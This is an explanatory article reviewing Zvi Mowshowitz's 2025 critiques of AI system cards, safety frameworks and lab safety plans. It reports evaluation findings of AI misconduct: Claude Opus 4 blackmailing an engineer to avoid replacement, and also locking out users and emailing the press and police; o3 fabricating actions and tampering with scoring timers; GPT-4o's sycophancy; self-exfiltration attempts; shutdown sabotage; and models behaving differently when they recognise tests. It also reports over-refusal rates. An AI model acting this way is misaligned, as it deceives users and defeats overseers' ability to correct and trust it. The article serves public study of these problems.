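# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 reviews of AI models, safety plans and policy

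## What are these posts, and how does Mowshowitz judge a system card?

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. It has mainly covered artificial intelligence since 2023. He publishes a numbered roundup of AI news every week (*AI #125* dates from July 2025), and between roundups he writes long posts on single subjects, such as a new model or a company's safety plan. Many of the posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in the dangers of advanced AI. Mowshowitz thinks AI could kill everyone, and he reads company documents with that possibility in mind.

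His posts on new models mostly follow one pattern. He goes through the company's document passage by passage, quoting each one and responding in anything from three words to several paragraphs. He treats benchmark scores the same way. He then presents other people's reactions, mostly from X (formerly Twitter), with his comments in between. He often covers a major release's safety and capabilities in separate posts. He began his coverage of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with the safety documents because it was a frontier release (one at the leading edge of the field), and covered its abilities in a later post, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*.

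The documents are system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is the company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds designed to trigger before a model reaches those levels. Outsiders can use the system card to check whether the company followed its framework.

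In 2025, AI companies published safety reports largely under voluntary pledges. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) traces these pledges to two meetings. At the White House in July 2023, several companies agreed to publish reports on major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In Seoul in May 2024, a wider group, including Elon Musk's company xAI, promised to be open about capabilities and risk assessments.

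### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model, but not a "reasoning" model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* covers both safety and capabilities, and the safety section is short because he found little to dispute.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reported no significant increase in risk over the company's existing models. Mowshowitz wrote, "I buy it," and the test results support him. In hacking exercises where a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school-level problems, 16% of the college-level ones and 2% of the professional ones, with twelve attempts at each. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that the model could complete half of tasks lasting about 30 minutes. OpenAI's safety group rated the model medium risk for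 persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously.

Mowshowitz could have pressed harder, though. OpenAI's conclusion to the same card states that the model "increases certain risks", which is hard to reconcile with the card's introduction. METR also cautioned that tests of a finished model allow only limited assurances. His discussion of the card covers neither point. He also noted "some signs" of needless refusals, with a question mark, although OpenAI's figures show them clearly. On one set of requests combining text and images, GPT-4.5 complied with 31% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1, two earlier OpenAI models.

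Mowshowitz's only real objection was to OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", which the philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out. The statement appears in the original card of 27 February, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI then removed it. This did not satisfy him, because some of the company's safety commitments apply only to frontier models. He wanted OpenAI to state officially that GPT-4.5 was one, and to adopt a rule that any future model trained with more computing power than its predecessors would automatically count.

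OpenAI justified the sentence in the card by explaining that GPT-4.5 brought no new frontier capabilities and scored below o1, o3-mini and the company's "deep research" system on most of the dangerous-capability tests. So there were two definitions of a frontier model, one based on what the model can do and one based on how much computing went into it. Under the first, a company learns whether its commitments apply only after it has run its own tests on the model. Within weeks, in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

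Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge), ran GPT-4.5 through six evaluations. The model took no scheming actions on three of them, whereas o1 had schemed on all six. In the test of self-exfiltration, where a model tries to copy itself out of its developer's control, GPT-4.5 made the attempt in 2% of cases. In those cases it went on deceiving when the testers asked follow-up questions. The conditions were extreme, as the testers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, urged it to be creative and proactive, and given it a scratchpad described as hidden.

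Mowshowitz quoted these conditions in full and still held that readers should worry about the 2%. He borrowed the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, who said that a tiny leak in a dam matters to an engineer, even though nobody will get wet this week, because it is evidence about the dam. The model had been told to do anything for its goal, so it may have merely followed instructions, though that would explain the attempt better than the later deception. OpenAI's appendix also doesn't give the number of runs, so the 2% could represent very few events. Mowshowitz kept the claim modest and added that the result was no more worrying than what people should already have learned from earlier models.

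### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all. It was already a bad week for the company. An earlier version of Grok had been praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler", an episode Mowshowitz covered in *No, Grok, No*. When Nolan asked xAI whether a card existed or would appear, the company did not answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, did reply in public to the charge that nobody had tested the model. He said that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no results.

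xAI had published no system card for Grok 4, so Mowshowitz relied on other people's evidence. In *AI #125* he quoted Boaz Barak, a researcher at the rival company OpenAI, who called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and criticized the lack of a card, of any information about dangerous-capability tests, and of any sign of whether safety training had taken place. Mowshowitz thought Barak was too generous, and added that OpenAI's own precautions were plainly insufficient too. He also cited a tester posting as Eleventhsavi0r, who had asked Grok 4 for instructions for making a chemical weapon and received pages of them without using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). Grok 4 also had no check on requests about suicide methods, and Mowshowitz expected this to get someone killed unless xAI fixed it quickly.

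Barak argued in his post that everyday safety and catastrophic safety depend on the same practices of testing, publishing results, building safeguards and monitoring after release, and that a company without the habit will be unready when the stakes rise. This is a reply to a sceptic who might say that a model's willingness to produce vile text reveals little about whether anyone could control a far more capable one, and so has no bearing on the catastrophes Mowshowitz cares about most. Mowshowitz also distinguished between a company being careless and a problem being unsolved, a distinction he took from the writer Sarah Constantin. He wrote that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model never misbehaves, but that avoiding this much misbehaviour was not so hard. Later evidence supports his view of Grok 4 itself. Microsoft states on its catalogue page *Grok 4* that its own evaluations found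 the model less aligned than the others it tested and sold through the same service, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

In the capabilities post, *Grok 4 Various Things*, Mowshowitz is just as suspicious of xAI's marketing. The company called Grok 4 the world's smartest AI. It claimed a score of 44% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 24%. Grok 4 came 66th on a site where people compared models on their own requests. Mowshowitz concluded that it did better on tests than in use, and was "okay" overall.

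xAI did respond to two of the faults. Asked its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web and found the MechaHitler jokes; asked for an opinion, it had looked up what Musk thought. The company changed the model's standing instructions and published the changes. Mowshowitz compared this to hitting moles as they pop up. He was glad, in fact, that xAI had not patched the faults before release, because then nobody outside would have seen them.

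xAI eventually published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It refers to a new Risk Management Framework published around the same time. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, found that the framework would reduce risk very little. To address the danger of misalignment, xAI required that a model, before deployment, have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. A model could lie in 49% of the test cases and pass. The critic also argued that the benchmark had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. According to the same post, Mowshowitz agreed and xAI had not replied. xAI has continued to publish model cards, including the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August 2026.

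Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. The Act defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated in the last days of December, includes a statement that it complies with the Act.

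### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and published an eight-page model card and a longer report on dangerous capabilities the same day. This was an improvement, since critics had faulted Google earlier in the year for releasing a model before its card. In *Gemini 3* (2025), Mowshowitz complained about what Google had left out. He found the safety report "highly frustrating to read" but agreed with its main conclusion that the model posed no frontier safety problem.

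Much of the complaint holds up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports everyday safety results only as changes from the previous model. For example, it lists unjustified refusals as up 3.7% without giving the starting rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to outside testers throughout as "third party evaluator(s)" and does not name them. The company states that it considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biological work, but it does not give those results.

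The section on manipulation annoyed him most, though he praised Google for testing for it when other leading companies did not treat it as a top-level threat. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues at a "higher frequency" than its predecessor but gave no frequencies. It also ran an experiment with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards of common arguments. Google published odds ratios comparing the two groups but not the underlying rates. Mowshowitz cites ratios of 3.44 and 3.57.

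An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other:

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of chatbot users who changed their minds and p₀ the share of flashcard readers who did. With an odds ratio of 3.5, p₁ is about 3.4% if p₀ is 1%, and about 78% if p₀ is 50%. The published ratio fits both results, though only the second would be alarming, so Mowshowitz was right that the number means little alone. He was also right that the design mixes the instruction to persuade with the permission to use dirty tricks, so nobody can tell which caused the effect. The confusion is worse than he described, because the comparison group had no chatbot at all.

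Mowshowitz also inferred that the manipulation figures must be pretty bad because Google would not publish them, but this inference is weaker. Google was just as vague about results that it found reassuring. It called the rate of overtly harmful responses in an outside test of some 75,000 prompts "low" without giving a figure. Habitual caution explains this vagueness about as well as concealment does.

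Google did publish numbers for cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the previous generation, which kept it above Google's alert threshold. Google judged it still short of the critical level because it solved none of 13 new, more realistic challenges from start to finish. Mowshowitz objected that when a model passes the old test, the company produces a new one and does not show it. That is a little unfair, because Google gave the score and described the general design, though it withheld the details. He had a better point about two of the 11 successes, in which the model had found an unintended shortcut. Google discussed these only as a scoring question, but Mowshowitz considered the model's hacking of the test a finding in itself.

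Google's revision of its safety framework deserves as much attention as any of the missing figures. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google then revised the framework to weigh expected real-world harm more heavily than capability alone. Under the revised version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold, although it scored higher than Deep Think on some biology questions. The revision may well be sound. Google argues that the model lacks the hands-on knowledge that laboratory work needs, and Mowshowitz accepted that this might protect people for now, but he saw no good plan for noticing when it no longer does.

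Mowshowitz ended by asking Google for better alignment, safety and disclosure, and by saying he might make Gemini 3 his everyday model. Within months, Google's disclosure had slipped again. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), he reports that Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, with a large jump in benchmark scores, but published no safety results. After correcting its first statement, Google said the added capability did not trigger its framework's requirements. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin's point that this gives companies a reason not to disclose risks, since doing so brings scrutiny that companies disclosing nothing avoid. Line-by-line reviewing is open to the same problem, because a longer card gives the reviewer more to criticize. Mowshowitz partly corrects for this by treating a missing card as worse than a bad one.

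### Reactions as evidence

His use of social media is harder to defend, and he has made the case against it himself. In *On GPT-4.5*, he wrote that impressions of a new model come from small samples, are not systematic, and depend on trusting whoever reports them. The same post includes an example in which Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, asked the public to judge five pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If the newer model's answers were better, the public chose wrongly on four of the five pairs, and Mowshowitz on three.

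He kept using such reactions because he thought the alternatives were failing too. Companies train towards the popular benchmarks, and no benchmark captured what seemed new in GPT-4.5. He therefore combines all the evidence and discounts sources he distrusts. For Grok 4, he set aside praise from Musk's admirers and from people who had looked only at its scores. Readers cannot repeat that weighting, but they can check his account of a system card against the card itself, so those parts of his posts are more dependable.

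## What did he conclude about the behaviour of the year's new models?

### o3 and o4-mini

Users' stories about OpenAI's o3 agreed with the company's own measurements. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with a smaller model, o4-mini. Both were reasoning models that could search the web, run code and use other tools. In his first review, *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz called the upgrade a big deal and thought o3 was excellent at combining tools. Soon afterwards, in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, he admitted that he had mentioned the model's fabrications in the first review without appreciating their extent. He was still using o3 for most of his questions.

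OpenAI had measured part of the problem before release. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives results for PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people. o3 got 59% right and made up an answer to 33%. The older o1 got 47% right and made up 16%, while o4-mini got 36% right and made up 48%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims, so it is right more often and wrong more often. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because o3's additional answers were more often wrong than right. If the figures are shares of all the questions, o3 answered about 92 in every hundred and o1 about 63, and of the 29 extra answers, 12 were right and 17 wrong.

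The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. The oddest behaviour users reported was o3 inventing actions, which PersonQA does not measure. When one researcher asked where to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to check a café's details. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, caught three inventions in about ten hours of use, including a false statement about himself in an email he was about to send. Mowshowitz wrote that o3 did not seem to lie to him, and suggested that his custom instructions might explain this. He then added that it had just made things up about summer camps.

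He blamed reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the scorer intended. Developers train reasoning models by trial and error, strengthening whatever earns a high score, so if a fabrication gets past the grader, the model becomes more likely to fabricate again. The evaluator METR found o3 doing something similar in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer.

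Whether o3 was "lying" is less clear. Some readers on LessWrong pointed out that claiming to have spent a weekend reading a document fools nobody and gains the model nothing. They thought o3 was improvising what a person might say. Others replied that a model trained to satisfy an automated grader would make such claims. The phone calls fit both explanations. Apollo Research, the firm that had tested GPT-4.5 for scheming, found a better example of lying. It gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and gave a false account when an administrator asked about it. But Apollo had strongly nudged the model towards its goal, and both new models scored lower than o1 on its scheming tests.

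Mowshowitz found some comfort in how implausible the models' fabrications were, because everyone could see them. He also expected companies to work on the problem, since a model that makes things up is a worse product. He was unsure whether they would remove the behaviour or only the visible part of it.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday 24 April 2025, and users soon found that it flattered them absurdly. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version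 the next day, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight on each one affects the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

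The update then passed nearly all of OpenAI's checks. The automated tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the test and trial results over these testers' judgment. But the trial was poor evidence, because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval.

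Mowshowitz had thought OpenAI's first explanation lacked substance. He welcomed the second and thanked the company for it, but called the failure it described a "five-alarm fire". He was shocked that OpenAI had launched despite a warning from expert testers. He wanted the testers to have a veto, so that the company would have to persuade them before going ahead. OpenAI went some way towards this by promising to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics were good.

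He was less impressed by the promise of a new sycophancy test. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Mowshowitz thought every principle in it needed a test, and that OpenAI kept testing for problems it knew about and missing the others. He also noticed that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Emmett Shear, a technology executive whom he quoted, explained that this matters because a model that cheats at pleasing people learns to manipulate them, while one that cheats at mathematics just produces bad mathematics.

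Willison was warmer, delighted with the detail and comparing the post to a good engineering report on a service outage. John Pressman, who writes about language models, thought that outsiders still could not tell whether the cause was a deployment mistake or something much worse. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had said too little about how training produced the sycophancy, but thought its account was enough to condemn the decision to launch. He even counted this as good news, because a company can stop making obvious mistakes.

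That judgment is well supported, because it rests on OpenAI's own account. The extent of the harm the update did is less clear. Mowshowitz cited a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, but he noted that such cases predated the update and that he did not know how common they were.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, with a system card of more than 120 pages. One test in the *System Card* (2025) soon drew more attention than anything else. The testers had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They left it only two options, which were to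 blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement was more capable and shared its values, and it did so more often when the replacement seemed to have different values. Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, so the testers had blocked those options.

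In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz called the result a warning about future models. He thought it was "essentially impossible to trigger unless you're actively trying to" in present ones. He also doubted that Anthropic's models were unusual. Palisade Research, an outside group that experiments on AI models, had found that o3 sabotaged its own shutdown even when told to allow it. Aengus Lynch, a researcher working on the blackmail tests, said he had seen blackmail from every leading company's models. Mowshowitz believed him but admitted that the evidence was not yet public.

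He concluded that Opus 4, o3 and similar models have something like a general drive to preserve themselves. This is an old argument in AI safety, known as instrumental convergence. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep existing, because it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off. The instruction to think about long-term goals helped trigger the blackmail, which he took as support for this view.

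One critic, Matt Popovich, drew the opposite lesson. He argued that the theory had predicted AI would do such things unprompted, whereas here the testers had goaded a model into playing a part. Mowshowitz replied that being able to goad it is itself evidence for the concern. It is, but it is weaker evidence than he needed for a general drive, because a model that has read a great many stories might recognize the plot and continue it. Fortune (2025) concluded more modestly that a model given survival-like aims and denied ethical options is capable of unethical strategic reasoning. Mowshowitz also quoted Drake Thomas, who pointed out that earlier Claude models attempted blackmail in these tests too, yet Sonnet 3.7 did not seem to have blackmailed anyone in ordinary use.

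The other finding that caused an uproar was about whistleblowing. When testers gave Opus 4 powerful tools, told it to "take initiative" and showed it users committing serious wrongdoing, it would often lock the users out of systems or email the press and the police. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described this on X, and one of his sentences spread widely without the conditions he had described. Many people concluded that Anthropic had deliberately built a model to inform on its users. A developer who posts as Theo got o4-mini to behave the same way in 15 minutes.

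The writer Scott Alexander asked whether people really wanted AI workers that would never report a crime, however vile. Mowshowitz saw the point but sided with those who want today's AI systems never to contact the press or the authorities unprompted. He thought it was fine for an AI to refuse an order, but not to actively turn against the person who gave it. A reader commented that calling the behaviour an accident did not fully defend Anthropic, which still had to say why it should not train the behaviour away. Mowshowitz replied that nobody knows how to remove it cleanly, since training on one behaviour changes others.

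A less famous part of the card is more worrying. Apollo tested an early version of Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that they advised against using it even inside Anthropic. The model tried to write self-spreading programs and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed. Early versions also followed harmful standing instructions, including ones to plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only training data that dealt with such instructions. It restored the data, made other changes, and believed this largely solved the problem.

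Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for admitting the mistake and said the admission raised his trust on balance. But he saw no sign that Apollo had tested the final model, and thought Anthropic should let Apollo test again. This is his most important criticism, because the outside testers' strongest warning was about a version that Anthropic then changed, and the card offered only Anthropic's own assurance that the changes had worked.

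Mowshowitz thought that publishing all this plainly should not have counted against Anthropic. He quoted David Manheim's comparison with a car company that is the only one to count the people its cars kill. That company would look monstrous beside its rivals, and would have the clearest reason to improve. Yudkowsky, who is usually harsh on AI companies, argued that Anthropic had looked for these problems voluntarily, so anger at its report would teach it to stop looking or stop reporting what it found. Yudkowsky thought people should press OpenAI to run similar tests, or ask lawmakers for independent inspectors whose reports a company cannot suppress. He was still willing to blame Anthropic for building a more powerful model in the first place.

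The argument is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic was not quite neutral in presenting the exercise. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". This does not make the 84% figure false, but it makes the public reaction less surprising, since people were likely to repeat a scenario chosen for its vividness and leave out the caveats.

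Anthropic later wrote a roughly 60-page report arguing that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker said they called it a risk report because the field lacked the rigour other industries expect of a safety case.

The blogger nostalgebraist also doubted that Opus 4 was secretly dangerous, but said that little of this confidence came from the card. He suggested that a company that had released a deceptive model, wrongly believing its checks were sufficient, would have published much the same card. Mowshowitz acknowledged that a clever enough model might hide its deception, but thought too much else in the card counted against Opus 4 doing so, since it had done its worst things openly and described them as it went.

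### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported progress on the faults that had annoyed o3's users. In one test in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI asked the models questions about images but left the images out. o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 9%. OpenAI also ran a monitor for deception on conversations representative of ordinary use, and it flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. This was a real improvement, though at ChatGPT's scale 2.1% is still a great many responses.

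Another reason many users were upset was that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. People who had grown attached to the older model protested until the company brought it back for paying subscribers. Flattery can't be the whole explanation for the protest, because OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic version months earlier. But the protest shows why Mowshowitz's advice about user feedback is awkward for a company to follow, since its customers may want what it should be wary of giving them.

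### Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and evaluation awareness

By the autumn, nostalgebraist's question had become a practical one. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can make test results a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. Anthropic had already seen it in Opus 4, which sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it was probably in a safety test. Mowshowitz gave this only a few lines in May. He wrote that Opus "often totally knew", then that the behaviour was still rare, and he credited Anthropic with taking it seriously early.

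A little arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose a model recognizes a share *a* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate b₁ when it recognizes a test and at rate b₀ when it thinks the situation is real. The testers will measure

b = a·b₁ + (1 − a)·b₀

but b₀ is the rate that matters to users. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it spots a test, and spots 80% of them, a measured rate of 1% means a real rate of 5%.

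The simplest way to estimate *a* is to count how often the model mentions being tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported such remarks in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. Using 13% for *a* would raise a measured rate of 1% to only 1.15%. Because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, Anthropic also suppressed activity inside Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing artificial situations. In some of these experiments the model misbehaved more often, so at least part of its good behaviour had depended on recognizing the test.

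Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that recognises the blackmail scenario as staged may play the villain because the story seems to call for one.

Good scores have become hard to interpret, as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, shows. Anthropic has since reported that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards, including Opus 4.5, scored zero on a blackmail test where Opus 4 had reached 96%. It credits training on principles and on stories that explain the reasons for good behaviour. That training may well have worked, but the blackmail scenario was famous by then, and Anthropic had already seen published research end up in a model's training data. Early versions of Opus 4 had taken on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own earlier experiments after about 150,000 transcripts from that work were included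 in their training data. A zero on an unfamiliar test would therefore be much more convincing.

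## Why does he doubt the companies' plans for keeping AI safe?

In early 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described its plan for keeping AI safe as it reaches and passes human ability. Mowshowitz praised both companies for writing down their plans but doubted that either plan would work when it mattered most.

### OpenAI's assumptions

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is a short statement of principles. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work, to arrive in one sudden leap. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from what happens.

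Mowshowitz's reply, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, judges OpenAI's document very good given its assumptions but rejects three of them. The first is that there will be no abrupt changes, which OpenAI states. The other two are that AI will remain a "mere tool" and that economic life will stay recognizable. Mowshowitz inferred these from OpenAI's list of risks, which leaves human society in place throughout.

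His objection to the "mere tool" idea applies even if developers solve alignment, so that every system does what its user wants. Once human approval no longer improves an AI's decisions, a company that still requires it will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and must drop the requirement or lose business. Each decision to hand tasks and authority to AI makes sense for the company making it, but together these decisions leave people in charge of very little. Jan Kulveit and colleagues had described this process in January 2025 as "gradual disempowerment".

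One of Mowshowitz's readers offered automated stock trading as an example, which supports both sides of the argument. Trading firms removed people from individual trades, but exchanges can still halt the market when prices fall too fast, because the same rule binds every firm. So the argument depends on whether anyone can impose such rules on AI, across countries as well as companies. Mowshowitz wrote that coordination on the necessary scale "might be borderline impossible", though he also thought people have a chance only if they manage it.

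He gave much less support for his doubts about the economy. He defined "economic normal" as a world where savings keep their value, basic rights survive, and water, sunlight and oxygen don't become much more expensive. OpenAI predicts that the world will change more than it has since the 1500s, and he pointed out that all the change since the 1500s fits within this definition. He called it unsafe to assume that economic normal will continue, but offered no separate argument against that assumption.

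Mowshowitz and OpenAI partly agree on how to handle abrupt jumps in AI capability. Mowshowitz supported releasing models and learning from them for now, although he thought OpenAI did this mainly for commercial reasons that happened to coincide with safety. He wanted the company to use its releases partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI also accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable, and that it may then limit the model to trusted users. They disagree about how much warning there will be. Mowshowitz counted GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 among the jumps that had plausibly happened already. He feared that a later jump in capability would both defeat existing safeguards and make their failure more dangerous.

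Another critic found OpenAI's use of the word "continuous" confusing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives only its author's views. The author explained that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, and that a predictable trend can still be far too fast to manage. The response also quotes an earlier admission by OpenAI, missing from the new document, that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. The author wanted OpenAI to stop racing to build superintelligence and to accept the burden of proving it safe.

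Mowshowitz asked for less than this, but his argument goes further in one respect. A company that solved alignment would have answered most of the MIRI response but would still face gradual disempowerment.

OpenAI also relies on stacking safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Mowshowitz replied that they would tend to fail together. He gave no figures, but an example shows how much this matters. Suppose safety training has failed and four other safeguards remain, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four fail is

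P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If they always fail together, it is one in ten. Mowshowitz expected something close to one in ten, because the skills that get a model past a safety test also help it past monitoring and investigation. He thought that in a crisis the four might be worth one at most. He made an exception for misuse and for many accidents, where a failure at one layer need not spread to the rest. This is a strong objection to multiplying the safeguards' failure rates, though he cited no measurements of how often real safeguards fail together.

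OpenAI hopes to use more intelligent models to align their successors. Mowshowitz agreed that alignment methods must improve as AI does, but worried that with this method alignment would degrade from one model to the next, like a copy of a copy. Google DeepMind explained in more detail how AI might help with alignment.

### Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach in 145 pages and groups severe dangers into four areas. Misuse is a person deliberately using AI to do harm. Misalignment is an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is an AI system causing harm without realizing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

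Google's plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, and structural risks, including gradual disempowerment, to new norms and institutions. Mowshowitz respected Google for being open about what it was not trying to solve, but repeated that solving alignment would not be enough. He also thought the four areas were a poor fit for a case where a person might let an AI make more and more of their decisions and end up worse off, although nobody had misused anything and the AI had made no particular mistake.

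Shah and colleagues assume that AI's general capabilities won't jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They still allow for very fast progress, because AI may speed up its own development. The assumption lets them plan for the next few generations of models and put off planning for later ones. Mowshowitz found the assumption frightening. He named GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as fairly sudden jumps, and wanted Google to decide in advance who could raise the alarm about another one and what would happen next.

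A commenter on LessWrong, apparently one of the paper's authors, replied that these jumps were well within the paper's definition of continuity and that the approach should handle larger ones. The commenter suggested that a release can look like a leap to users when the developer has seen steady progress. This is a good answer about capabilities, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's other point, that behaviour can change suddenly while capability rises smoothly. For example, a model that gets slightly better at deception every month may have no reason to deceive until it can fool its monitors.

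Google's main defence against misalignment is amplified oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge the outputs of AI systems more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues set a very high standard for it. The judgments should be as good as those of a person who understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to think. One approach is debate, in which two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other should expose it so the judge can penalize the first. Developers use such judgments to train the model, and look for unusual situations in which it might still behave badly.

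Mowshowitz objected that Google's plan would detect misalignment but not produce alignment. Google would train the model until the bad behaviour it could detect had stopped, which might only teach the model to look aligned. This objection is a little unfair, because Google's paper also covers training for unfamiliar situations and containing a model that turns out to be misaligned. Mowshowitz had read those parts, but he thought they described standard methods that Google simply expected to keep working.

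He also doubted that the detection would work. An AI's reasons might be impossible to put into words, and two evenly matched copies might find a way to collude. In chess, the debaters can play out the game to see who was right, but most disputes can't be checked this way. In a separate discussion on the Alignment Forum, a defender of the plan said that the debaters don't need to care about the truth, because debate sets up a game in which honesty is the winning strategy. Theorems come close to proving this under certain assumptions, but the defender admitted that they often show only that honesty is one of the winning strategies, and that training may not find it.

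Mowshowitz proposed a test that Google could run before superhuman AI exists. Google could ask people who can't program to judge programming work with help from AI, but without lessons or outside resources. Varying the judges' skill would show how large a skill gap the method can bridge.

It is a good idea, and researchers had already tried something close to it. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. People got 88% right with help from a debate between AI models that had read the stories, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program verified the quotations. Mowshowitz's version is harder because his judges would lack skill as well as information.

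### Training on a model's reasoning

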